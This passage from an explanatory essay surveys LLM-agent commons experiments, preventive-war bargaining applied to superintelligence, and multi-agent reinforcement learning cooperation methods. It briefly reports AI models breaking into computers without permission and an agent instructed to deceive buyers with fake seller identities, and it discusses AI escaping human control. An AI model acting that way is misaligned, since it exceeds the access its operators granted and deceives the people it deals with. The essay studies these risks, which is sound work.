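Rehm then had models vote repeatedly on variants of one expulsion law. The law passed 8 percent of the time when it named someone who would leave at once, 15 percent when the expulsion was immediate but nobody was named, and 55 percent when the expulsion would come later and nobody was named. The delay therefore had a larger effect than leaving out the name.

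Agents do worse when they can't talk to each other. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim with Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized Chinese model. With an ordinary prompt, the resource lasted about three of the 12 rounds on average. When the researchers asked each agent to predict the others' choices and respond to them, it lasted about four. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first, which is the same fear that leads to the bad outcome in a stag hunt.

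The resource lasted about ten rounds when the prompt asked each agent to work out first what the whole group should do and then what its own part was. The same model could therefore ruin or sustain the resource, depending on how the researchers told it to reason.

### An energy reserve that refills itself

GovSim shows that agents overuse a resource, but not whether sensible selfish agents would have done the same. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) designed *Draining the Energy Commons* to find out.

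Four copies of a model each manage one customer's electricity. Each customer needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and has 7.25 kWh left over from the day, leaving a shortfall of 2.75 kWh. The total shortfall is 11 kWh, which the agents can request from a shared reserve. Each agent can also switch off up to 3 kWh of its customer's demand. If it still doesn't have enough, it must buy expensive power from the public grid.

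The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts half full and refills much as a fish population grows. If it contains *S*, it gains *r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/60) each day, where *r* is a growth rate that the researchers set. With *r* at 0.611, the daily gain is:

| Energy in the reserve | Energy gained that day |
|---|---|
| 60 kWh | 0 |
| 45 kWh | 6.9 kWh |
| 30 kWh | 9.2 kWh |
| 15 kWh | 6.9 kWh |
| 5 kWh | 2.8 kWh |
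| 0 | 0 |

The reserve grows fastest when half full, because a nearly empty reserve has little to grow from and a full one has no room to grow. At that level, users can take up to 9.2 kWh every day without shrinking the reserve. This amount is called the maximum sustainable yield. Demand of 11 kWh is 1.2 times the maximum sustainable yield. The researchers changed the growth rate to test ratios of demand to yield of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2.

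At a ratio of 1 or less, the agents can meet all their needs without drawing down the reserve. Above 1, they have to give up a little. Even at 1.2, they could have sustained the reserve if each had used about half a kilowatt-hour less per night.

The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity supplied throughout the run and warned that draining the reserve would reduce its capacity for everyone, including that agent. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see what the others had taken, and they didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds. The table shows how far the reserve was below half full on an average night, counting nights above that level as zero.

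| Demand compared with maximum sustainable yield | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24% | 46% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% |

None of the three models overused the reserve until demand exceeded what it could replace, and then all three did. When demand was 1.2 times what the reserve could replace, they practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, after 14 to 20 rounds on average. An empty reserve refills only if the agents put energy into it, and they put in too little to restore it. They bought more than 90 percent of their expensive replacement power in the second half of the run, so most of the harm they suffered was self-inflicted.

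### Selfish, impatient or both?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared these results with two calculations. In one, a single planner chooses a policy for all four customers and counts everyone's costs. In the other, which they call open access, each customer counts only its own. Both depend on a discount factor, which measures patience. At 0.95, a cost ten rounds away counts 60 percent as much as a cost today, and at 0.90 it counts 35 percent as much. At a demand ratio of 1.2, the average shortfall in the reserve would be:

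| | Patient (0.95) | Less patient (0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| One planner for all four | 0% | 0% |
| Four selfish customers | 0% | 58% |

Patient but selfish customers would have kept the reserve healthy, because later shortages would hurt each of them enough to make restraint worthwhile. In Hardin's pasture, by contrast, self-interest is enough to cause ruin. The models' results resembled those of selfish customers with discount factors of about 0.90 to 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the failure came from giving too little weight to the future, rather than from self-interest alone.

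Free-riding still matters. A planner with a discount factor of 0.90 would also have preserved the reserve, so impatience alone doesn't empty it. In these calculations, the reserve runs out only if agents are impatient and also ignore the harm they do to others. A binding limit on withdrawals would therefore have preserved it even if the agents were just as impatient.

The result also depends on how patient the customers are, since selfish customers fully sustain the reserve only at discount factors of 0.94 or higher. The calculations are approximate and cover only customers who follow a fixed rule, such as always requesting the same fraction of what they lack.

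The experiment can't show whether the models planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to coordinate. More reasoning reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 46 to 10 percent even though its copies still couldn't communicate, which suggests that poor planning or understanding caused much of the shortfall. More reasoning didn't help GPT or Grok.

### Seven cars and two chargers

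Agents can also overload a resource that use doesn't deplete. A charging station with two places will have two places again tomorrow, however many cars arrive today. So impatience can't explain crowding there, and free-riding need not be the cause either.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied groups of seven agents that repeatedly decide whether to ask for one of a few places. If there is room for everyone who asks, those who asked gain a point and those who stayed away lose one. If too many ask, the scores reverse.

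Suppose seven cars share two chargers, and each independently requests a charger with probability 2/7 in each round. On average two cars request one, but more than two do in 32 percent of rounds. Now suppose the cars reason alike and act in groups of three, three and one, and each group independently requests chargers with probability 2/7. The average is still two cars, but the chargers are overloaded whenever either group of three requests them, which happens in 49 percent of rounds.

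Johnson's more sophisticated agents tended to form two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither group. When one group asked for a place, the other tended to hold back, so three or four agents asked in a typical round, which is too many for two places but not for four. These agents overloaded the system more often than agents that each flipped a coin independently when there were fewer than four places, and less often when there were four or more.

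The title claims too much, though. The main experiments used very small models (124 to 410 million parameters) that only predicted the next number in a list of past requests. A separate program turned the predictions into choices and contained the rules for forming groups. The coin-flippers also had an advantage, because Johnson set their probability to match the number of places, information the other agents lacked.

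In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with larger models and told them the number of agents and places. With four agents and two places, models such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 percent, and agents deciding by coin flip would have done so in 31 percent.

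This is weak evidence that more capable models coordinate worse, because the agents' assigned personalities and other settings also varied between runs. Personality had a large effect. With three agents and one place, cautious agents caused an overload in 25 percent of rounds, and optimistic agents did so in 89 percent.

The study's figures are also hard to reconcile. Nearly all the agents in its large-model runs with four agents belonged to a group whose members, on average, asked for a place during an overload in only 21 percent of rounds. With two places, an overload requires at least three of the four agents to ask, so if 72.5 percent of rounds were overloaded, the average would be at least 54 percent.

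Yuan and colleagues better isolated the effect of identical reasoning. Two copies of a model had to collect eight objects without communicating, and could collect an object only if exactly one of them chose it. With identical instructions and no randomness in their answers, the copies finished the task in 0.7 percent of runs. They kept choosing the same object, and after each clash both switched to the same next one.

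When the researchers called one copy the leader and the other the follower and used the special prompt, the pair succeeded every time. Labelled copies with ordinary instructions still failed. The failures were pure miscoordination, because the copies had the same goal and neither could gain at the other's expense.

### Agents that pay to think

Thinking costs money in practice, and *The Energy Society* by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) represents that cost as energy in its game. Five small models use energy on everything they write, and larger models use more per word. They earn energy by answering test questions and shut down when it runs out, unless another agent donates some. Each agent has its own energy budget, but they all draw on the same questions, and agents that correctly answer the same one split the reward.

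When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, none of them donated. The three smallest models earned more than they spent and never shut down. When the goal was to maximise the group's energy, the smaller models donated repeatedly to revive the two largest, which spent energy faster than they earned it. Two of the smaller models then sometimes shut down too, and no agent earned as much as it spent.

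Agents often wasted effort by choosing the same question. When they had selfish goals, this happened about 13 times per run if they could first recommend actions to one another and 21 times if they couldn't. Hansen and colleagues attribute the difference to the discussion, but more agents also stayed active without it, because talking used energy. Duplicate choices rose almost as much, to 19 per run, when the researchers kept the discussion but stopped deducting extra energy from larger models, a change that kept all five agents active.

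Selfish agents rarely harmed one another deliberately. When they could pay a small fee to make a question worthless, only one model did so, four times across all its runs.

### Price wars and fake sellers

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had five copies of a model run competing shops for a simulated year. Customers compared prices at a few shops and bought from the cheapest. When customers compared three shops, 87 percent of the shops run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67 percent of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt, but none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Each figure comes from only three runs.

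Ordinary price competition isn't a commons problem. Undercutting a rival resembles free-riding to sellers, since one shop's gain is another's loss, but customers benefit from lower prices, just as memory factories benefit from higher ones. The failed shops went further and sold below cost. That can pay off for a shop that outlasts its rivals, and the surviving Gemini and GPT shops charged more than three times the cost, but it was a mistake for the shops that failed.

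Instructions to keep prices above cost helped, but not when customers compared all five shops. When they did, more than 65 percent of the shops failed with every model, even if all five had those instructions. Karten and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on these markets, and it scored higher than all the other models on their measure of market health.

Their second market comes closer to free-riding. One dishonest agent posed as several used-car sellers and replaced each false identity when its reputation collapsed. When nine of the 12 sellers were fake instead of three, buyers made about six offers a round instead of ten. This kind of cheating can use up the trust that honest sellers depend on, though some of the drop came from buyers sensibly avoiding bad cars. The researchers had also told the agent to cheat, so the result doesn't show how often agents would choose to do so.

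### Taking what nobody offered to share

Outside simulations, AI models have already used computers without permission, as in the 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that Claude models entered. But the owners hadn't offered to share these computers, so these were intrusions into private property rather than overuse of a common pool.

An agent could cause the same kind of problem on its own by diverting its operator's money or computing power to another purpose. Quotas for sharing wouldn't stop an agent that ignores the limits on its access, so operators would need security and monitoring instead.

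### Would deployed agents behave the same way?

The experiments with identical copies partly resemble real deployments, because many companies build agents on the same few models, and those agents could all turn to the same supplier or server at once. But deployed agents have different tasks, instructions and information, which makes their choices less alike. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested only groups of copies, so their results don't show how a mixed group would treat the reserve.

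Deployed agents can often communicate, and most computing power has an owner who can meter it. The operator of a shared system can give each agent a quota, queue requests or add random delays so that identical agents don't all act at once. In the energy experiment, a limit of about 2.2 kWh per agent each night would have sustained the reserve even at a demand ratio of 1.2. Agents are more likely to cause a true commons problem when they use a resource that is hard to keep them out of, such as the attention of volunteer software maintainers.

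The games were also short. Agents that deal with each other for months could learn from a shortage or retaliate against a greedy partner. The energy agents couldn't retaliate, because they never saw who had taken what. Small excesses also have more time to add up in a longer run.

The wording of an agent's instructions may matter more than any of this. In Rehm's voting test under the harshest scarcity, agents accepted their own expulsion 91 percent of the time after reading a note about their duty to the community, and 2.5 percent after reading one about self-interest. An experiment with a single set of instructions is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave for an operator who wrote different ones. Most of the models tested were also small or cheap, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026.

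An operator that controls all the agents can correct most of these failures once it notices them, and in a typical run the energy reserve took at least a dozen rounds to empty. When the agents belong to competing companies, there may be no one with the authority to set quotas for all of them. In that case, the companies have to agree on limits themselves, and each has a reason to want a larger share for its own agents.

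## When does the danger come from shifting power instead of free-riding?

Two countries might agree on how to share the benefits of AI and still fight a preventive war, in which one attacks now because it expects to be too weak to enforce the agreement later. Free-riding makes AI dangerous because developers neglect the harm they may do to others. But preventive war could be most likely when AI does exactly what its owner wants, since that is what the owner's rivals would fear.

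### A promise that nobody can enforce

Suppose two sides have to divide a prize of 100 this year and another prize of 100 next year. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.8 this year, but only 0.2 next year. War costs each side 10, and whoever wins a war this year takes both prizes. Both sides know all of this.

The declining side expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 from a war this year, and the rising side expects 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Because fighting wastes 20, both would prefer a deal that gave the declining side 160 and the rising side 40. The rising side could offer all 100 this year and promise 60 next year.

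But next year the declining side would expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from fighting, so the rising side could offer it 10 and keep 90.

| | Declining side | Rising side |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 150 | 30 |
| The deal, if the rising side keeps it | 160 | 40 |
| The deal, if the rising side breaks it | 110 | 90 |

The declining side foresees this and attacks. It would attack even if it could set next year's terms itself, because the rising side would fight next year if offered less than 70. That leaves the declining side with at most 30 next year and 130 over the two years.

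This is a short version of a model by Fearon, who stresses that the declining side need not expect a later attack. It "fears the peace it will have to accept". By Fearon's account, for example, the Americans fought Iraq to stop it from gaining a hold over the oil they relied on. Nobody in 1990 thought Iraq would go on from Kuwait to invade the United States.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of war, which is that the shift in power must be larger than the amount war would waste. In the example, the rising side can secure 30 by fighting this year or 70 by waiting until next year. That increase of 40 is more than the 20 that war would waste.

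Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works the same way. Suppose two equally strong sides dispute a prize of 100, each loses 10 by fighting, and whoever attacks first wins 70 percent of the time. A side that negotiates gives its rival the chance to attack first. Each side expects 60 from attacking first, and no division of 100 gives both sides 60.

Concessions can shift power too. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. A deal over AI chips could have the same problem, since the chips one country gives up would strengthen the other in the next round of talks.

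The rising side can sometimes avoid war by limiting its own strength. Suppose it slows its growth so that the declining side would still win with probability 0.6 next year. The declining side could then count on 50 next year, which together with all of this year's prize makes 150, as much as it expects from war. The rising side gets 50 instead of the 30 it would expect from fighting. In a related case from *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021), a rising power keeps up trade barriers because a smaller market is less worth fighting over.

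### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that a state close to building it threatens its rivals because the state could lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may be able to dominate everyone else. They therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it is finished, and they expect this threat to make states hold back. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power that attacks another can expect to be destroyed in return.

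A state could escalate through five steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with its models, training data or chip factories, much as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme.
3. Open cyberattacks hit the power plants or cooling systems that its data centres need.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The state threatens other targets that have nothing to do with AI.

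Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. They want states to spell out what they would do at each step, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them. They also want an understanding that no one will fortify data centres, like the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

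They prefer this to a voluntary pause. Armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger the pause, and without a way to verify the pause, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also oppose a crash programme by the American government to reach superintelligence first, because China could see the site by satellite and would not wait.

Bargaining theory gives the idea some support. Liu and Wen cite a 2021 model by Schram in which a declining power avoids the need for war by starting low-level conflicts that slow its rival's rise. A country that is falling behind in AI could use sabotage in the same way.

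Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence promising but think it would only slow AI development, not stop it permanently. They also warn that sabotage could escalate into military conflict, and that if developers learned to keep hackers out, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

A second difficulty is that wrecking a data centre may do little to settle the race. In the example, a war this year decides both years' prizes. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) criticizes the standard theory for not explaining how fighting solves the commitment problem. If victory decided only this year's prize, the declining side would expect 70 from fighting this year and 10 next year, a total of 80, well below the 110 it gets from peace. Sabotage is worthwhile only if it delays the rival long enough to matter,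 or if the saboteur can keep doing it.

Deterrence also requires each side to know which projects would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can expect to lose its project if any one rival considers the risk unacceptable. But AI capabilities can't be counted by satellite as missiles can, so a nervous rival might attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence. The threat also fails to deter a state that expects sabotage whatever it does, because that state has no reason to stop.

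### Would states really attack?

Researchers disagree widely about whether a country would attack a rival to stop it from building superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see good reasons to doubt it. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless research.

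The outcome in this example depends on the cost of war. If fighting cost each side more than 60 instead of 10, the declining side would take this year's 100 and keep the peace, even though it would get nothing next year. Historians have found preventive motives in many wars. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but none of those powers had nuclear weapons. Fearon also doubts that fear of decline alone was enough to cause the First World War. Russia's growing army alarmed German leaders, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans, but he thinks this mainly made Germany more willing to take risks.

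However, Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, since China claims the island and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

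Visible proof would matter because a side that is unsure it will decline has less reason to fight. Suppose the declining side in the example is unsure whether power will shift, and expects its odds to stay at 0.8 if it doesn't. If it receives all of this year's prize, it prefers peace as long as it thinks the chance of a shift is below one in three. Evidence that raised its estimate to one in two would lead it to attack.

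The shift may also be smaller than people fear. Some writers expect AI to find a rival's missile submarines or shoot down its missiles, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. Fearon discusses this in an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it gives a lasting lead. But even a mistaken fear of being disarmed could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

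As long as governments regard superintelligence as science fiction, they therefore have little reason to bomb anyone over it, but they also have little reason to guard against losing control of it. Warnings that persuade them to take AI seriously could make them more careful with the systems they build, but also more afraid of everyone else's.

### Can a leading country reassure the others?

A leader that doesn't want to dominate its rivals still has to convince them that it doesn't. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could do this if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Rivals would have to believe that the United States wouldn't use this advantage to threaten their survival.

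Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. Consequences that would deter the United States today might do little to deter it once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders may take office or current ones may want different things once domination is possible.

Making a sacrifice doesn't help much to show that a country is peaceful. In many disputes, a country can prove that it is serious by making a sacrifice that a bluffer wouldn't make. But a country that secretly plans to dominate has even more to gain from avoiding an attack in the meantime than a peaceful one does, so it would willingly make the same sacrifice.

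A penalty that applies only if a country breaks the deal works better in principle. In the example, the rising side gains 50 by breaking the deal, so it would keep its promise if it had left a deposit worth more than 50 with a neutral party. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. They also see serious problems with this idea. A deposit big enough to matter might be politically impossible, and AI could raise the value of domination until the deposit was trivial by comparison. A country strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be strong enough to take its chips back.

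The most complete way to reassure rivals would be to make domination impossible, for instance by building AI that refuses to help with it. Developers don't yet know how to make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check that no secret system lacked the safeguard, and that the AI's harmless-looking inventions couldn't be turned into weapons.

More ordinary measures include giving Congress more say over the use of force, tightening oversight of secret weapons programmes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Patell and Guest don't expect any one of these to be enough. Some could backfire, since new rules for AI weapons might suggest that the weapons are close.

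They are more hopeful about reassurance in realistic cases, where rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would abuse it. A rival that gave each of these an independent 50% chance would put its risk of being dominated at one in eight. Reassurance would then only have to keep that risk below the level at which the rival would risk a war. It might not have to last forever if the rival expected to catch up.

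Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have proposed related strategies. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning or slowing the race. Resilience fits the bargaining model well because a country that can withstand AI-enabled attacks loses less power when a rival pulls ahead.

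### Where the two explanations disagree

| | Free-riding | Shifting power |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is harmed?** | Everyone, including people with no part in the race | First the side that falls behind, then both sides if they fight |
| **Do more rivals matter?** | Usually, because each bears less of the harm it causes | Two are enough, and the speed of the shift matters more |
| **What does transparency do?** | Exposes those who cut corners, but doesn't remove the temptation | Calms rivals if it reveals limits, and alarms them if it reveals a lead |
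| **Does a slowdown help?** | Yes, if enough developers join | Yes, if it keeps any side from pulling far ahead |
| **What must an agreement guarantee?** | That everyone is careful now | That the strongest side will keep its word later |

Adding rivals has mixed effects in both accounts. Polborn's model of reckless competition became safer with more players. In the sabotage standoff, each extra rival country might attack, but it might also hold a deposit or help enforce a deal.

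Greater openness would not prevent the war in the example, because both sides already know everything and still fight. Openness addresses private information, which is a separate cause of war. Powell gives a case in which learning more brought war closer. In the late 1930s, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became more certain that it could not accept his demands, and so more willing to fight.

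Slowing down alone has different effects in the two cases. Under free-riding, a developer that slows down to protect the public bears the whole loss and shares the benefit. When the danger comes from shifting power, a leading country that slows down alone may gain from it, as the rising side did in the example, because its rivals no longer have a reason to attack. But if the country in second place slows down alone, it falls further behind, which could make war more likely while making accidents less likely. Even a joint slowdown can go wrong if it lets the follower overtake, because the old leader then becomes the declining side and has the same reason to attack.

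The two kinds of agreement also need different enforcement. Countries can punish one another for skipping safety tests by skipping tests themselves or by imposing sanctions. Fearon notes that such retaliation can't sustain cooperation when one betrayal might eliminate the victim. A country that fears permanent domination would therefore need a guarantee that still works after its rival has become too strong to punish.

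An agreement has to prevent accidents and reassure rivals, and it can do one without the other. If every country adopted excellent safety standards, the leader would be less likely to lose control of its AI, but its rivals would have as much reason as before to fear a leader that kept control. If the leader instead fully reassured them about its intentions, it could still lose control of its AI by accident.

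### A state with both motives

A state that races because it fears a rival's lead can also give too little weight to a catastrophe that would strike everyone. Suppose racing cuts the chance that a rival will dominate the state from 50 to 20 percent, but adds a 10 percent chance of a global catastrophe. The state counts domination as a loss of 100 and its own share of the catastrophe as a loss of 200. The rest of the world would lose 2,000 in the catastrophe.

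Racing reduces the state's expected loss from domination by 30 and raises its expected loss from catastrophe by 20, so it races. If it gave the harm to other people even a tenth of full weight, the 20 would become 40 and it would stop. It would also stop if a partial guarantee from its rival halved the loss from domination, because racing would then reduce that loss by only 15. Either change is enough because the state races only if it both fears domination and largely ignores the harm to others.

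If the state thought domination as bad as the catastrophe, racing would save it 60, and giving outsiders a tenth of full weight would no longer stop it from racing. If it considered only its own losses, it would accept up to a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

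Sabotage can have mixed motives as well. If a country's AI project might escape human control, disabling it protects the whole world, but the saboteur alone risks retaliation. Other countries may therefore each wait for someone else to act, which is ordinary free-riding. A country that fears being dominated by the project's owner has a stronger private reason to act. So the threat of sabotage may be weakest against a project that is reckless but seems unlikely to give its owner much power.

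### How to tell the motives apart

The two motives should produce different reactions to the same news.

- **A rival proves that its AI is under control.** A state that feared only an accident would relax. One that feared domination would worry more, because AI that obeys its owner is more useful as a weapon.
- **A rival offers a believable guarantee of shared power.** A state racing out of fear would slow down. A free-rider would accept the guarantee and go on neglecting risks to other people.
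- **The rival gives up.** A state racing out of fear would have no reason to hurry. A free-rider could also slow down, but it would still skimp on precautions that mainly protect foreigners.

Governments' behaviour so far doesn't suggest that fear of a rival gaining a decisive lead dominates their decisions. Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be racing to superintelligence, and that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins, yet his government has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China with conditions. A government that believed its survival depended on staying ahead probably wouldn't allow this, though some officials might hope the sales will keep China dependent on American suppliers.

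Another possible motive for talk of a race, the third, is technology companies' wish to avoid accountability, as Abiri argued. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from the industry, though some of these people probably believe the story. If Chinese leaders came to believe it too, they might start to race, which would justify a fear that began as an exaggeration.

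A government's preparations would be better evidence than its speeches of whether the danger comes from shifting power or free-riding. If it expected a preventive attack, it would move its data centres underground, guard them against missiles and spend heavily on spying on rival projects. Free-riding would require none of this, and would show up instead as skipped safety tests and weak rules for the government's own companies.

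## Would cooperation methods from multi-agent learning work on developers?

Computer scientists have found several ways to get selfish AI agents to share a resource without ruining it. Most of this work uses multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), which trains several agents at once by trial and error in an environment where their actions affect one another. The designer can change the agents' rewards or the environment's rules. Nobody has that power over AI companies, so each method has to be checked to see whether it relies on conditions that the race between developers lacks.

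### Learning to strip an orchard

A common test is an apple-picking game, which *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses to study overuse. Agents move around a grid and earn 1 for each apple they pick. How fast an apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain nearby.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowing at each step | Average wait |
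|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the orchard resets. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Firing earns no reward and takes time the shooter could have spent picking. The agents can't talk, and each learns only from its own rewards.

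The researchers tracked four measures for the whole group:

- **Efficiency:** how many apples the agents collect per step.
- **Sustainability:** how late in the episode they collect them, on average. Steady picking gives about 500, while stripping the orchard in the first 200 steps gives about 100.
- **Equality:** how evenly the apples are divided.
- **Peace:** how many agents are in play at a typical moment, rather than removed by the beam.

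For about 900 episodes the agents were clumsy, and apples stayed plentiful. They gradually learned to head for the densest patches, and they stopped using the beam because it brought them nothing. Then they became so good at picking that in one recorded episode they had stripped the orchard by the halfway point. At the worst stage they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

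The recovery began after about 1,500 episodes, when agents learned that removing a rival with the beam left more apples for themselves. They first did this when apples were scarce, and later even when apples were fairly plentiful. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the orchard recovered, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used the orchard much less sustainably.

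In another experiment, only one of 12 agents had the beam. That agent drove the others out of a small territory, kept the apples there healthy and collected more than any other agent. The others stripped most of the remaining orchard. When all 12 had the beam, inequality was greatest on maps whose walls made territories easy to defend.

The agents also fought more than was best for the group. Late in training, an agent did better by firing the beam regardless of what the others did, but the total harvest would have been highest if seven agents had never fired.

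### Agents that dislike inequality

One remedy is to change the agents' rewards. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave agents a simple version of envy, where an agent loses points when others are ahead of it, or guilt, where it loses points when it is ahead of them.

Suppose one agent has recently picked 10 apples and four others have picked 6 each. Each of the four trails the leader by 4 apples and is level with the other three, so its average gap is 1. At the strength of envy that worked best, each of the four subtracts five times that gap, so its 6 apples are worth only 1 to it. That gives it a reason to fine the leader. In this version of the game, a fine takes 1 from the agent that imposes it and 50 from its target.

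One envious agent among five was enough to keep the orchard going, but the group lost a large part of its harvest to fines. Envy didn't help in a second game, where apples grew only if somebody cleaned a polluted river, because fining idle agents doesn't clean the river. Guilt worked better there, and in groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned while the others picked. But most of the group had to have this motive, since an agent without it could live off the others' work.

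### Retaliation that ends

Agents can also stay selfish and reward each other's restraint. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) describes an agent that learns both a cooperative strategy, which maximises the two players' combined reward, and a selfish one. It starts by cooperating and tracks how much its partner has gained in total by not cooperating. When that total passes a limit, the agent plays selfishly just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then cooperates again.

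They tested it in a game where each player has coins of its own colour. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's, that other player loses 2 points.

| Strategy | Score with a partner of the same kind | Loss from facing a selfish partner, compared with being selfish too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of being selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 58 | −41 |
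| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Retaliate, then forgive | 63 | 16 | 33 |

Forgiving agents did nearly as well together as pure cooperators, and they were the only agents whose partners did better by cooperating. An agent that retaliated forever after any unexpected move scored only 2 when paired with another of the same type, because it mistook harmless differences in play for cheating. Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that both sides agree on what cooperation means, an assumption that failed in the concert game.

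### Punishment that pays for itself

Punishing cheats is a public good, because everyone benefits but only the punisher gives something up. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested how much this matters. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could give up 10 of their own payoff to take 3 from another agent's. An agent that punished a defector received a reward of 7 in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2.

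Cooperation spread under every arrangement tested when punishing earned an agent a reward of 2, but always failed when punishing reduced its reward by 3, because the agents didn't learn to punish. It failed even in groups where agents could see one another's reputations and choose their partners, so that a good reputation might have attracted more partners.

Groups cooperated the most when both victims and bystanders could punish, but these groups also earned the least in total, partly because agents kept punishing cooperators by mistake.

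### Contracts that change the payoffs

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies agents that can sign binding contracts. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other player 1.5, so both get −1.5 when only one defects. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both will sign, because they expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

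They proved that if one agent may propose any such contract and the others may refuse it, the only stable outcomes are those with the highest total reward. In experiments, contracts produced the highest possible total reward in the prisoner's dilemma with two, four and eight agents. In the apple game, agents who picked from sparse patches had to pay the others. With four or eight agents, the total harvest was at least as large as when one controller learned to run all the agents.

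The proof has awkward conditions. The agent that proposes the contract keeps the entire gain, and the result can fail if two agents are allowed to propose one. The contract must also be able to identify who deviated. No agent can refuse to transfer reward, since the software does it automatically.

### Trying the methods on people and language models

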